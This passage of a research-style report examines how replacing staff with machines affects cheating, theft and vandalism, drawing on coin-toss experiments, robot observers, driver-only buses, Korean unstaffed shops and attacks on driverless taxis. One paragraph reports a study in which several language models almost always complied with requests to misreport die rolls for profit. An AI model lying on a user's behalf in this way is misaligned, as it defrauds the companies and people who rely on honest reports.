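| ROBOT (machine, recorded voice) | 69 | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| FORM (machine, text) | 161 | 62.0% in 2013, 61.3% in 2014 | 23.4% |

The cheating rate is the share of losing tosses that people reported as wins, so it doesn't show how many people cheated. A rate of 23.4 per cent could mean that nearly a quarter of the group lied about every losing toss, or that everyone lied about nearly a quarter of their losing tosses. The actual pattern was somewhere in between. In 2013, 7 per cent of the FORM group claimed ten wins out of ten, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand attempts.

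People cheated about three times as much on the form (FORM) as on the phone (CALL), and the result was almost the same in both years. People typing to a person (CHAT) also cheated significantly less than people typing into a form, and the difference between CHAT and CALL could easily be chance. People in ROBOT cheated about as much as those in FORM and significantly more than those in CALL. So it mattered whether a person was receiving the report, but hearing a human voice did not reduce cheating much.

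Two earlier studies, by Abeler and colleagues and by Conrads and Lotz, found no significant difference in cheating between reporting by telephone and by computer. Maréchal and colleagues object that these studies changed both the presence of a person and the use of voice or text. But their own comparison of CALL with FORM also changes both and shows a large difference, so the objection doesn't explain why the results differ.

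### Why a recorded voice did not help

Maréchal and colleagues believe that people cheat less when reporting to a person than to a recording because they want to look honest, and the pattern of lies supports this. Honest tossing produces eight or more wins 5.5 per cent of the time. Among people who reported to a person, 8.4 per cent claimed such a score, compared with 20.9 per cent of those who reported to a machine. Scores of six or seven were about equally common in both groups, and more common than chance would produce. People were therefore willing to lie to a person too, but they mostly told lies that a person would believe.

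Fear of punishment seems a poorer explanation. Participants who described themselves as cautious about risk did not cheat significantly less than others, and a person's presence did not affect them significantly more than it affected others.

The researchers also asked 156 other people to imagine taking part. These respondents expected to feel much less of another person's presence in ROBOT than in CALL, and to care much less about the impression they made. They overestimated the effect, predicting 7.3 wins with the machine and 5.9 with the person, when the actual averages were about 6.0 and 5.4. Their answers show that people find the explanation plausible, which is weaker evidence for it than behaviour would be.

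An experimenter welcomed all participants and arranged their payment, including those who used the form. Removing the person only for the moment of reporting was enough to raise cheating. If the same holds in business, an employee who reviews a chatbot's refunds the next morning might catch some false claims but would do little to restore the shame of lying to a person.

The effect was worth about 1.60 francs per participant. At the reported success rates, participants who used the form collected around 2.30 francs more than an honest person would expect, and those who called collected around 0.75 francs more. Whether a company should pay someone to answer the phone to reduce cheating depends on how long the calls take and how much customers can gain by lying.

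ROBOT used a recorded voice in 2014 that asked for heads or tails and gave callers no reason to think it understood anything. An AI agent that holds a conversation and asks about odd details may feel more like a person, but this experiment can't show how much that would reduce the difference in cheating.

### Cheats who choose the machine

In the second experiment, 380 new participants first reported the results of ten coin tosses on the online form. They then tossed the coin ten more times and chose whether to report those results by form or by calling the experimenter. Overall, 49.5 per cent chose the form, but people who had claimed more wins in the first round were more likely to choose it. For each win above five, the probability rose by 5.9 percentage points, so someone who had claimed ten wins was roughly 30 percentage points more likely to choose the form than someone who had claimed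 five.

Maréchal and colleagues suggest that companies could look for fraud by offering customers both channels and checking the claims of those who avoid a person. Choosing the machine would be weak evidence against any one customer, because about half of the participants chose the form and many people dislike telephone calls for innocent reasons. The researchers acknowledge that offering a machine channel might also attract dishonest customers. A company that closes its telephone line can't use this method, because honest and dishonest customers all have to use the machine.

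The researchers invited a random quarter of the participants to report the second set of tosses, and 88 did so. Those who had chosen the form reported 65.9 per cent wins, and those who had chosen the call reported 59.7 per cent. The formula gives cheating rates of about 32 and 19 per cent. The difference was borderline significant, and became statistically significant once the researchers controlled for participants' backgrounds. Even the callers cheated far more than callers in the first experiment. Maréchal and colleagues suspect that honest people, who had less to gain, were more likely to drop out, or that practice made participants bolder.

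### Chatbots, tax software and auditors

Other researchers have since found similar effects in settings closer to business. *Human vs. algorithmic auditors* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Biener and Waeber, in which people reported random draws more honestly to a human than to a chatbot. It also describes a 2020 study by LaMothe and Bobek, who found people more willing to misreport their taxes to a computer program than to a human professional. LaMothe and Bobek attributed the difference to a weaker sense that somebody was there. However, a company handling a real refund or insurance claim may check the story.

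*Human vs. algorithmic auditors* reports an experiment at Paderborn University in Germany in which 170 students each drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 from an urn of 100 and privately entered its number on a computer. One student in each session won €15 times the number they reported. The researchers had made 95 of the cards twos without telling the students, so they could identify almost every individual lie.

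The winner then faced an audit, which a human carried out with numbered balls in some sessions and a computer program in others. If the student reported r and had really drawn a, the auditor checked the card with probability r/10. When the card did not match the report, the student was punished with probability (r − a)/r. The overall risk of punishment was therefore

r/10 × (r − a)/r = (r − a)/10

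A punished student received only €7.50 times the true number. A student who drew a two and admitted it would win €30. Reporting a six instead carried a 40 per cent risk of punishment, but paid 0.6 × €90 + 0.4 × €15 = €60 on average. Lying as much as possible was therefore the most profitable choice for anyone who didn't mind the risk.

Half of the students knew these rules in detail. The others knew only that a human or a machine would decide whether to check the card and whether to reduce the prize.

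| Auditor and rules | Students | Share who lied | Average number reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, rules explained | 48 | 48% | 3.06 |
| Machine, rules explained | 41 | 49% | 3.17 |
| Human, rules hidden | 43 | 40% | 3.21 |
| Machine, rules hidden | 38 | 58% | 4.16 |

The differences in the share who lied could be chance, but the size of the lies changed. With a machine and hidden rules, 18 of the 22 liars reported a six, and small lies almost disappeared. Liars in this group overstated their number by 0.7 more than those facing a human with hidden rules, and by 1.3 more than those facing a machine whose rules they knew. The researchers suggest that people who can't calculate the risk see little point in a moderate lie, since any lie might be caught. This does not explain why the human auditor with hidden rules had a weaker effect. The comparison also covers only the 17 and 22 students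 who lied, and random assignment does not guarantee that these two groups were alike.

When the rules were known, replacing the human auditor with a machine made no detectable difference. This is compatible with the Zurich results because every student in Paderborn typed the report into a computer, whichever auditor came later, so none had to tell a person a false number. The human auditor mattered only to students who won the prize, whereas a caller in Zurich had to lie to somebody immediately. A company that replaces its auditors with software may therefore lose less to cheating than one that replaces the clerks who take claims.

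### Robots and avatars that watch

A machine can also be present while people do a task that doesn't involve it. In *Robot Presence and Human Honesty*, Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues (2015) gave 60 people in Pittsburgh the quick task of judging which half of a square contained more dots. In some rounds, choosing one side always paid 10 cents and choosing the other paid 1 cent, whatever the right answer was. The researchers measured cheating as the share of errors towards the better-paid side minus the share towards the other, to remove honest mistakes.

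This index was 0.286 for people alone in the room, 0.199 with a robot that looked around from a nearby table, and 0.201 with an experimenter who did the same. Neither observer could see the participant's screen. The robot seems to have lowered the index as much as the human did, but the evidence is weak because the difference from being alone reached significance only when the researchers combined the two observer groups and used a one-sided test. Overall accuracy did not differ between the three groups.

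Petisca, Esteves and Paiva (2019) found that, in a die task, a robot that only watched reduced cheating, while one that gave instructions and chatted did not. Perhaps the scripted remarks made it obvious how little the robot understood. A follow-up experiment with 123 people tested this by having the humanoid robot Pepper react to their scores. Before each throw of a virtual die, participants silently guessed whether the top or the bottom would show the higher number, and they reported their guess afterwards. When a score was suspiciously high, the reacting robot commented on the participant's luck or told them not to cheat. Another robot made small talk whatever the score.

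In the last twelve throws, people alone in the room claimed to have guessed right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent beside the robot that made small talk and 60 per cent beside the one that reacted. An honest player would be right about half the time, so the coin-toss formula gives cheating rates of 52, 44 and 20 per cent. People cheated clearly less beside the reacting robot than when alone, but the difference between the two robots fell just short of statistical significance. The reacting robot's effect may also be partly due to its accusation, since the experiment did not include a robot that tracked the score without commenting on it.

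Mol, van der Heijden and Potters (2020), in *(Not) alone in the world*, put 118 people in a virtual pub with a slot machine that showed two numbers. Participants chose a side in their heads, saw the numbers and then said which side they had chosen. They claimed the side with the higher number 66 per cent of the time when a virtual man stood close and stared at them, 71 per cent when the pub was empty, and 74 per cent when the man sat in a corner with his phone. Only the difference between the staring man and the man with the phone was significant. *Human vs. algorithmic auditors* cites this experiment as evidence that people cheat less with an attentive avatar than alone, but the difference between those two conditions was not significant. The results raise the possibility that people cheat more in front of a plainly uninterested observer than when alone.

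These findings can be reconciled with the Zurich experiment. Maréchal and colleagues compared a machine with a person, while most of the robot experiments compared a machine with an empty room. People can cheat more with a machine than with a person and still cheat less than they would alone. The ROBOT system in Zurich also recorded whatever people reported and gave no sign of detecting unlikely scores. The machines that reduced cheating either reacted to the score or left people unsure what the machines could detect. Hoffman and colleagues expect a robot that merely looks around to lose its effect once people discover that it does nothing else, much as people in La Rochelle and Trikala learned that the minibus would always stop.

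In a study outside the laboratory, a watching robot failed to deter people from taking reserved food. Forlizzi, Saensukopa and colleagues (2016), in *Let's Be Honest*, left a tray of snacks with a "Reserved" sign in a university common area. They compared sessions with nobody at the table, with a person quietly reading there, and with a robot that moved its head and blinked.

| Observer | People who passed | Looked at the table | Took a snack |
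|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 308 | 106 | 9 |
| Person | 210 | 95 | 2 |
| Robot | 303 | 219 | 15 |

The robot drew attention to the snacks but did not stop people from taking them. People waved at it and asked its permission to take a cookie, and one student had a friend turn it around so that he could take one unobserved. Hardly anyone took a snack in front of the person at the table, who avoided eye contact and said nothing. But the numbers are small, and 13 of the 15 people who took a snack in front of the robot did so in a single session. Some of them had just seen someone else do it. The robot was also a novelty, and a security robot would stop being one after a month in the same building.

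### Pictures of eyes

If feeling watched is enough to change how people behave, a picture of eyes might have the same effect as an observer. In 2005, Haley and Fessler reported that stylised eyes on a computer screen made people more generous in a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. In 2006, Bateson and colleagues found that people paid more into the honesty box of a shared coffee room when a picture of eyes hung above it. Some evolutionary psychologists attribute such results to humans having evolved in small groups, where a bad reputation was harmful, and argue that people still react to even slight signs of an observer.

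Later attempts to repeat the effect have often failed. Mol and colleagues cite a 2013 count of ten laboratory studies that found it and five that did not. In 2017, Northover and colleagues published two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and concluded that artificial signs of surveillance do not increase generosity. Most of this research concerns giving rather than cheating. Cai and colleagues found that a picture of eyes had no effect on cheating for one's own gain, while Oda and colleagues found that it reduced lies told for the benefit of others. These results suggest that painting eyes on delivery robots would probably have little effect on how people behave around them.

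### Guilt, and machines that do the lying

Machines may also reduce the guilt people feel after cheating. In Hoffman and colleagues' experiment, participants cheated equally whether they worked beside the robot or the human, but they rated their guilt lower with the robot, at an average of 1.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.4. The difference only just reached statistical significance. In surveys, people also say that deceiving a robot is wrong but that they would feel little guilt about it.

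People can now also have a machine lie for them. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid 597 people up to 6 cents for each of ten die rolls, depending on the number reported. About 95 per cent of those who reported their own rolls were honest. When people had to give a machine explicit rules for what to report, about 75 per cent were honest. When they could obtain a lie without stating one, simply by turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent were honest.

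When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, however, they asked a machine to cheat no more often than they asked another person to. Many human agents refused to cheat fully even though obeying would have paid them, whereas GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 79 per cent. The models complied less often when explicitly forbidden to misreport. All four are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. A company still faces the problem that a customer's AI agent may submit a false claim to the company's AI agent, so that no person has to tell the lie or hear it.

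### From coin tosses to fraud, theft and vandalism

People who cheat in these tasks also tend to break rules elsewhere. Maréchal and colleagues cite studies linking coin-toss results to breaking prison rules, misbehaving at school, being absent from work, travelling without a ticket and adulterating milk. These links help to identify who is likely to misbehave, but not how many more people will do so once an employee has gone. The level of cheating also varies too much between experiments to provide a figure. For example, 95 per cent of people who reported their own die rolls to Köbis and colleagues did so honestly, although they too were dealing with a computer.

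Exaggerating an insurance claim is the crime that most resembles the coin task, since the customer knows something that the company doesn't and can misreport it slightly. The stakes are higher, though, and shame that prevents a two-franc lie may not prevent one worth two thousand francs. Mol and colleagues found that people cheated more when a lie was worth €10 than when it was worth €5. Real claimants also risk prosecution, which could deter them even when they feel no shame. Some evidence from real debts suggests that personal contact still matters when more money is involved. Maréchal and colleagues cite a study of bank customers, who were less likely to default on a loan if an employee had called them than if they had only received a letter. The data were observational, so the customers who got a call may have differed in other ways.

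Theft is further from what the coin-toss experiments measured. Someone who gets four heads and reports six can tell himself that he nearly won, but someone who steals a bottle of whisky has no such excuse. The snack tray is closer to shoplifting than any coin toss, but only 26 people took from it in nine sessions.

None of these experiments involved vandalism. Participants lied in private, for money, and harmed nobody they could see, whereas someone who throws eggs at a taxi earns nothing and may enjoy an audience. The experiments isolate one deterrent, the fear of looking bad in front of one other person. Losing that deterrent should matter most for people who care what a stranger thinks of them, and such people are probably more common among customers who inflate a claim than among people who attack cars in the street.

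## Records from buses without conductors and shops without staff

Companies were removing staff long before AI could replace them. British bus companies were phasing out conductors in the 1970s, and South Koreans have opened thousands of unstaffed shops over the past few years. Both changes are natural experiments, in which somebody other than a researcher decides which places lose their staff. They involve real damage and theft, which the coin-toss experiments did not. But the managers and owners were trying to save wages and did not assign staff at random, so the places with and without staff may differ in other ways too.

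### Damage on Manchester buses

Sturman's *Damage on Buses* (1980) compared 99 double-deck buses from two Manchester garages. Mayhew and colleagues had first published the study in 1976. Forty-eight buses had only a driver, 29 also had a conductor, and 22 dual-purpose buses had a conductor on about 80 per cent of journeys. Drivers could watch the upper deck only in mirrors. Conductors also spent most of their time downstairs, but they could come up at any moment.

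Over five evenings, Sturman inspected the parked buses and scored the holes, tears, writing and scratches at each seat from 1 to 3 by size. The final scores leave out scratches, which followed a different pattern from the other damage and may have come from passengers' baskets and umbrellas.

| Type of bus | Buses | Damage per seat, lower deck | Damage per seat, upper deck | Upper deck ÷ lower deck |
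|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 48 | 0.22 | 5.12 | 23 |
| Dual-purpose | 22 | 0.12 | 2.47 | 21 |
| Conductor, front entrance | 12 | 0.23 | 2.70 | 12 |
| Conductor, rear entrance | 17 | 0.37 | 1.97 | 5 |

The upper decks of the driver-only buses had about twice as much damage as those of any other type, a difference very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). These buses were also the newest, so vandals had had the least time to damage them. A quarter of them already had some hard-wearing plastic seats, which the company fitted only where vandalism was common. On the lower deck, the driver-only buses had no more damage than the front-entrance buses with conductors. Removing the conductor therefore seems to have increased damage mainly on the upper deck, where no employee was left. The rear-entrance buses had the most damage on the lower deck, but they were the oldest, and some of it was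 probably ordinary wear.

The dual-purpose buses had hardly more damage upstairs than the buses with a regular conductor. This doesn't show that an occasional conductor is as good as a permanent one. If damage depended only on the share of journeys without a conductor, the dual-purpose buses should have scored about 2.8, against an average of 2.3 for the two conductor types. A difference that small could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

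On every type of bus, the back seat of the upper deck had the most damage. It was the only place where no other passenger could see what people were doing. On the rear-entrance buses, which had their stairs at the back, the front of the upper deck had more damage than the middle. Sturman suggests that vandals avoided sitting near the stairs because somebody might come up and surprise them. That is plausible, but the location of the damage did not differ significantly between the two types of bus with conductors.

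These results bear on the disagreement between Felson and Elffers about bystanders. Passengers on the upper decks of driver-only buses did not make up for the missing conductor, which is what Felson would expect. But the damage to the back seat suggests that being visible to strangers still had some deterrent effect, which is closer to Elffers's view.

Differences in who sat on each deck are unlikely to explain why the upper deck had more damage. On 47 journeys by driver-only buses, Sturman estimated that children under 16 made up 21 per cent of passengers upstairs, 14 per cent downstairs and 48 per cent on the upper deck's back seat. Even if children did all the damage, a share one and a half times as large upstairs could hardly produce 23 times as much damage. People who felt like misbehaving may also have chosen seats where nobody would see them, so supervision may have partly determined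 where the damage happened. But their choice of seats can't explain why driver-only buses had more damage overall.

The study was small, and nobody checked Sturman's scores. Sturman saw no reason to think the routes with conductors attracted fewer vandals, but had no measurements to confirm this. Every bus also had a driver, so the study included no buses without staff. The upper deck of a driver-only bus is the nearest equivalent to a driverless taxi with riders inside, though its passengers knew a driver was downstairs.

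The company estimated that vandalism cost it about £150,000 a year. Sturman thought driver-only buses might save money only if the company left most of the damage unrepaired or fitted tougher seats.

### Violence against bus crews

In January 1989, an MP asked the British government how the spread of driver-only buses had affected vandalism and violence. According to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, the minister Michael Portillo replied that there was probably no simple correlation, and that recent research on assaults on bus crews indicated less risk of violence on driver-only buses.

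This is compatible with the damage in Manchester because removing the conductor removed a possible victim of assault as well as someone who could stop passengers from tearing seats on the upper deck. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1985), the government's spokesman said that conductors made up 30 per cent of London's operating staff but suffered about 71 per cent of the assaults. London Regional Transport, which ran the buses, had found conductors more than four times as likely to be assaulted as drivers working alone. Conductors walked round the bus collecting fares, and fare disputes were the largest single cause of assaults. Lord Underhill, who had consulted union officials, put them at 47 per cent of cases in 1982 and 49.5 per cent in 1983.

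Staff can also avoid assaults by enforcing fewer rules. Underhill said that on many routes even drivers thought very carefully before challenging people over fares. In a study of attacks on transit staff, Jenkins found that nearly 25 per cent of the assaults with a clear trigger began when employees were performing mandatory duties such as enforcing fares or smoking bans. Some of the drop in violence may therefore have occurred because staff let passengers break more rules.

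The number of recorded assaults on London bus staff did fall as conductors disappeared. Hansard (1989) gives 1,358 in 1985 and 823 in 1988, and Commercial Motor's *Staff assaults rise* (1990) gives 896 in 1989, a fall of 34 per cent over four years. A rough calculation shows whether the change in buses could account for this. Let a driver-only bus have one unit of assaults and a bus with a conductor four. In January 1985, 54 per cent of London's buses were driver-only, so the average was

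0.54 × 1 + 0.46 × 4 = 2.38

By 1990, about 760 of London's 5,000 or so buses were open-platform Routemasters. If those were the only ones still carrying conductors, the average had dropped to

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.45

That is a fall of 39 per cent, slightly more than the recorded fall. However, London Buses had also installed screens to protect drivers in 1986, and the police had changed how they patrolled the buses, so the match may be a coincidence. Drivers working alone still face violence. The transport union TSSA reports more than 800 physical assaults and hate crimes against London bus drivers in 2024, though this count covers different offences from the older counts.

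Portillo's statement was also about crews, and passengers may have fared differently. Underhill told the Lords that passengers on double-deck buses were increasingly at risk, whether or not there was a conductor. Hansard's *London Transport women passengers* records that when an MP asked how many women had been attacked on each type of bus, the reply was that London Regional Transport kept no central record of assaults on passengers. The records therefore can't show whether removing conductors prevented violence or exposed passengers to more of it.

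About 800 of the nearly 1,200 assaults on London bus crews reported each year in the early 1980s led to time off work. In 1987, a Routemaster conductor was stabbed to death.

### Thefts from South Korea's unstaffed shops

Unlike the buses, South Korea's unstaffed shops usually have no employee on site. They sell ice cream, snacks, stationery, clothes and many other goods, often all night. In almost all of them, customers scan and pay for their goods at a self-checkout, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Service without a smile*. The owner only needs to drop by to restock and check for problems.

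In March 2021, police began counting thefts from unstaffed shops separately. The totals appear in Asia Economy's *Are Police Becoming Private Security Firms?*, published in August 2026.

| Period | Recorded thefts | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| March–December 2021 | 3,514 | 351 |
| 2022 | 6,018 | 502 |
| 2023 | 10,847 | 904 |
| 2024 | 10,769 | 897 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 11,015 | 918 |

The 2021 figure for these thefts covers only ten months, which inflates the common newspaper claim that they have tripled since then. Asia Economy's *Unmanned Store Theft Surges 71%* also overstates the rise, since the monthly average grew by only 43 per cent from 2021 to 2022. Yoo's *100,000 Unmanned Stores Are Theft Blind Spots* reports about 200 cases a month in March and April 2021 but 517 in October, which is already above the 2022 average. Thefts may have risen that quickly, or officers may have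 needed some months to get used to the new category, in which case even 43 per cent is too high.

The largest jump, of 80 per cent, came between 2022 and 2023, and the count has barely changed since. The Financial News' *‘Stealing Lightly’ on the Rise as Unmanned Stores Proliferate* (2026) dates the separate category from 2023, although police had already published counts for two earlier years. If police changed how they classified cases in 2023, some of the jump could be due to that change.

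The Financial News and Asia Economy, both citing police data, give 10,769 as the number of thefts in 2024. Korea JoongAng Daily gives the same number for 2023 and 2024 together. This appears to be a mistake, because the same article reports over 10,000 thefts in 2023, which would leave fewer than 800 for 2024.

Theft from other shops was rising too. Police recorded 179,517 thefts of all kinds in 2020, according to Yoo, and The Financial News reports that 20.1 per cent of them, or about 36,000, were from shops and other commercial premises. By 2024 the share was 31.2 per cent, which works out at roughly 57,000 thefts, including 10,769 from unstaffed shops. The remaining 46,000 or so were over a quarter more than the 2020 total for all commercial premises. Some of the increase at unstaffed shops might therefore have happened even if they had been staffed.

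The Financial News also reports that police recorded 81,329 thefts of 100,000 won (about $75) or less in 2024. Even if every recorded theft from an unstaffed shop was that small, these shops would account for only 13 per cent of the total, which contradicts the newspaper's claim that most such thefts happen there.

Self-checkout makes it harder to tell theft from error. Someone who pays for four ice creams and leaves with five may have stolen one or miscounted. A shop assistant could have asked at the door, but an owner who sees the recording the next day has to call the police or let it go. Other cases leave less doubt. Asia Economy's *Are the Parties Watching?* describes three women in the city of Paju who hid their faces, scanned their shopping, laughed at a sign warning against theft and left without paying.

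### How many thefts per shop?

A count of thefts says little about risk without some measure of exposure, such as the number of shops in which the thefts could have happened. South Korea has no reliable figure. Daum's *Police vexed by petty complaints from unmanned store owners* cites a National Fire Agency count of 6,323, which includes ice cream shops and laundrettes. Yoo gives an estimate of about 100,000 and explains that nobody counts them officially, because an owner needs only an ordinary business registration. With the 10,847 thefts of 2023, these figures give very different rates:

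10,847 ÷ 6,323 = 1.7 thefts per shop per year

10,847 ÷ 100,000 = 0.11 thefts per shop per year

The average shop has a recorded theft about every seven months if the lower estimate of the number of shops is right, and every nine years if the higher one is. Much of this 16-fold difference may be due to counts defining "unstaffed shop" differently. For example, a count might include or exclude laundrettes, which have little to steal, and convenience stores that have staff by day but none at night.

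The trend is just as uncertain. Korea JoongAng Daily cites data from the payment company Samsung Card showing that the number of unstaffed shops rose by 314 per cent between 2020 and 2025, or about 33 per cent a year if growth was steady. The estimated change in thefts per shop depends on how one treats the police counts.

| Comparison | Change in thefts | Change in shops | Change in thefts per shop |
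|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2024, using the ten-month count | × 3.06 | × 2.35 | +31% |
| 2021 to 2024, with 2021 scaled up to twelve months | × 2.55 | × 2.35 | +9% |
| 2021 to 2025, with 2021 scaled up to twelve months | × 2.61 | × 3.12 | −16% |

So the risk to an individual shop may have risen, fallen or stayed about the same while the national total roughly tripled. Samsung Card's data also leave out payments through third-party platforms, and The Financial News says they cover franchise outlets, so independent shops may have grown at a different rate.

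Finding out how much theft the assistants had prevented would require comparing the unstaffed shops with similar shops that kept their staff, allowing for differences in opening hours, customers and stock. Without that comparison, even an exact rate per shop would not be enough. Sturman had such a comparison for the buses. The Korean figures do not include one, so they are much weaker evidence about the effect of removing staff, although they cover far more incidents.

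### Who steals

Most of the known offenders are young. Asia News Network's *Human-free retail is not risk-free* reports a Korean Institute of Criminology and Justice study in which teenagers committed 57.3 per cent of crimes at unstaffed shops and people in their twenties committed 16.6 per cent. Owners reported losing less than 10,000 won (about $7.50) in 38.2 per cent of cases, and a million won or more in only 0.9 per cent.

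Other sources give different proportions. The security company S-1 put teenagers at 52 per cent of thieves in its data for 2019 to mid-2023, according to Asia Economy, but Daum's *Behind the rise of unstaffed stores in Korea* gives the company's figure for 2020 to 2022 as 34.8 per cent. All such figures depend on identifying the thief, and children may be easier to catch than adults who plan ahead. Many of the shops also attract children because they sell ice cream and snacks near schools.

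Young thieves usually act together and often come back. *韩国低龄未成年人盗窃数量激增* (荆, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cites the institute's finding that minors who stole from unstaffed shops committed 12 offences each on average, nearly twice as many as adult offenders. About 92 per cent of these cases involved at least two people. Some people in the experiment with the snack tray and the robot also took food just after seeing someone else do it. Teenagers may feel more ashamed of refusing to join in while their friends are watching than of stealing.

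Children between 10 and 14 also have little to fear from the law. 荆 explains that after a theft, the child usually goes back into the care of a parent or guardian. F in the net-gain formula is then close to zero, so a greater chance of being identified adds almost no deterrent. An unstaffed shop also largely removes the main remaining deterrents, which are embarrassment and the chance that an adult will intervene.

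Thefts involving this age group rose from 5,733 in 2021 to 10,110 in 2025, and police and criminologists link the increase to the spread of unstaffed shops. The timing fits, but the figures cover thefts in all locations, not just unstaffed shops. *형사미성년자 가담 절도범죄의 양상 및 시사점 연구* provides some more direct evidence. It examines 103 thefts involving children under 14 that reached South Korean criminal courts between 2017 and 2021. Unstaffed shops were the most common target. The children mostly stole in groups of two or three, often between midnight and three in the morning, and the most common loss was between 100,000 and 1 million won. Cases that reach court are probably more serious than the average petty theft.

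Adults and professional thieves also steal from unstaffed shops. Yoo describes a suspect who took about 95 million won (roughly $71,000) in cash from payment machines at 36 shops. This has little in common with a child pocketing a snack, but the police count each incident as one theft.

### Who does the guarding instead

Police caught suspects in 4,127 of the 6,018 thefts recorded in 2022, or 69 per cent. Yoo attributes the high rate to camera footage. The rate overstates a thief's risk because it covers only thefts that owners notice and report. Nobody knows the true reporting rate, but if owners reported one theft in five, the chance of being caught would be 0.2 × 0.69, or about 14 per cent. According to The Financial News, most owners report a theft only after going through their recordings, long after the thief has left.

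Officers told The Financial News that investigating a theft of a few thousand won can require a warrant to trace a bank account, as well as footage from neighbouring shops, alleys and public transport. Daum reports calls about thefts of 1,000 won (75 cents), and an owner who asked for a patrol every two hours. Another owner called an officer to move on primary-school pupils who had been sitting in an ice cream shop for hours. Drunk people settle in the shops at night, and homeless people sometimes sleep there. Many of these calls never appear in the theft statistics because they involve no crime. A shop assistant, acting as a place manager, would have dealt with most of them by asking people to leave.

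The recorded thefts give a typical owner little reason to hire that assistant. Even at the higher rate of 1.7 thefts a year, and assuming each takes 100,000 won, the recorded loss is about 170,000 won a year, or less than $130. Unreported thefts add to this, and some shops lose much more. The owner in Paju was preparing to close after losing millions of won. But most shops probably save far more in wages than they lose to theft, and their owners do not pay for the police.

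Police sometimes can't find anyone to confirm that a crime took place. In June 2026, police in Seoul arrested a man in his sixties for stealing from one unstaffed shop 70 times, and they recovered more than 60 soft toys, pieces of stationery and other items. Two months later, according to Asia Economy, they still had not opened a formal investigation. The owner was abroad, the shop was still open, and police had not been able to find out what was missing or whether the owner wanted to press charges.

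## Incident reports from driverless taxis

Waymo began testing self-driving vans in Chandler, near Phoenix, Arizona, in 2017. Over the next two years, people there threw rocks at the vans, slashed a tyre, tried to force vans off the road and, in one case, waved a revolver at a van and its driver. Police counted at least 21 attacks, according to KTAR News' *Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area* (2019). A Waymo representative told the station that only a handful of incidents had merited a police report. Much of what outsiders know about attacks on driverless taxis comes from police, companies, riders and newspapers, which do not all count the same things.

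### Attacks on vans with safety drivers

All the vans in the Chandler cases had a backup driver behind the wheel, as Stern points out in *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle*. Ryan Randazzo, who reported the attacks for the Arizona Republic, confirms this in KGOU's *Why Phoenix Area Residents Are Attacking Waymo's Self-Driving Fleet* (2019). So a person's presence does not prevent every attack. The drivers may still have deterred many attacks besides the 21 that occurred, but estimating how many would require a comparison with a similar number of empty vans on the same streets.

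According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, safety drivers in several cases told the police that Waymo preferred not to prosecute. Officers wrote that the company was often unwilling to provide video, and in one case an employee told them to get a warrant. Randazzo thought Waymo wanted to keep the attacks quiet because it was about to launch a ride service. Waymo denied that it was avoiding bad publicity and said it had given the police photos and videos when it reported attacks.

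The safety drivers could still witness an attack, call the police and take control of the van. Randazzo reports that one man in a Jeep forced Waymo vans off the road at least six times by braking hard in front of them or driving straight at them. Each time the safety driver had to take over, and Randazzo notes that the handover from machine to human is itself dangerous. The man's wife told a reporter that he "finds it entertaining to brake hard" in front of the vans. Even with a human witness, the police may not find the attacker. In neighbouring Tempe, a driver told police that somebody in a Camry had threatened him, but the police never found the car, according to Phoenix New Times.

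Some of these attackers would have been hard to shame. Randazzo says hardly any of the attacks followed a driving mistake and most came from general unease about the technology. That may understate how much people blamed the cars for specific dangers. The couple with the Jeep said a van had nearly hit their ten-year-old son in a cul-de-sac. The man with the revolver told the police he despised driverless cars and mentioned the pedestrian a self-driving Uber had killed in Tempe in March 2018. Someone who believes he is protecting his street may be proud to have the driver see him. If so, his S in the net-gain formula is negative, as it is for some protesters.

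At least one attacker got what he wanted. In August 2018, a drunk man stood in front of a Waymo van because, he told an officer, he was sick of the vans driving through his neighbourhood. The employee aboard declined to press charges and said the company would rather stop sending vehicles to the area, and the man received a warning. Avoiding a confrontation was probably cheaper and safer for Waymo, but it raised B for anyone else who wanted the vans off their street.

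Cars with a driver aboard also give way to people. In July 2022, a pedestrian ran out in front of a Waymo in Tempe at three in the morning. InsideEVs' *Pedestrians Attack Waymo Self-Driving Cars In Arizona, California* reports that the safety driver took over and braked without hitting the pedestrian, who then jumped on the hood and damaged the windscreen. Almost any taxi driver would have braked too. Any advantage a human driver has over the software comes in the seconds after braking, when the driver can reverse, shout or find a way round.

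Stern expected people to be even more likely to interfere with cars that they believed were empty. The Chandler cases can't test this because nobody attacked an empty van there. A researcher could test it by driving the same car with the driver sometimes visible and sometimes hidden. Jenness and colleagues used a similar disguise in a freeway study and found that other motorists did not cut in more often when the research car looked automated. But the study measured how ordinary motorists drive, and very few of them attack cars.

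Eric Meyhofer, who ran Uber's self-driving unit, said that people bullied the cars even though they were being filmed. According to Gizmodo, he described drivers who tailgated the cars or refused them their turn at four-way stops. Much of this behavior is rude rather than criminal, so drivers have little to fear from being recorded.

### Coning in San Francisco

By the summer of 2023, Waymo and Cruise, which was owned by General Motors, were running many cars in San Francisco with nobody aboard. An anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel discovered that a traffic cone on the hood would immobilize one of these cars, a tactic that became known as coning. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes two masked people running up to a car, setting a cone on its hood, checking that nobody was inside and leaving on electric bicycles. The car flashed its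 lights and stood there until somebody removed the cone.

The group opposed cars in general and objected to companies using the city as a testing ground. Its immediate target was the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator that was about to vote on whether the two companies could carry paying passengers at all hours. An organiser told reporters that the image of a cone defeating a car backed by billions of dollars was funny and would attract attention. The members presumably wanted as many people as possible to see the cones, but they wore masks that hid their own identities.

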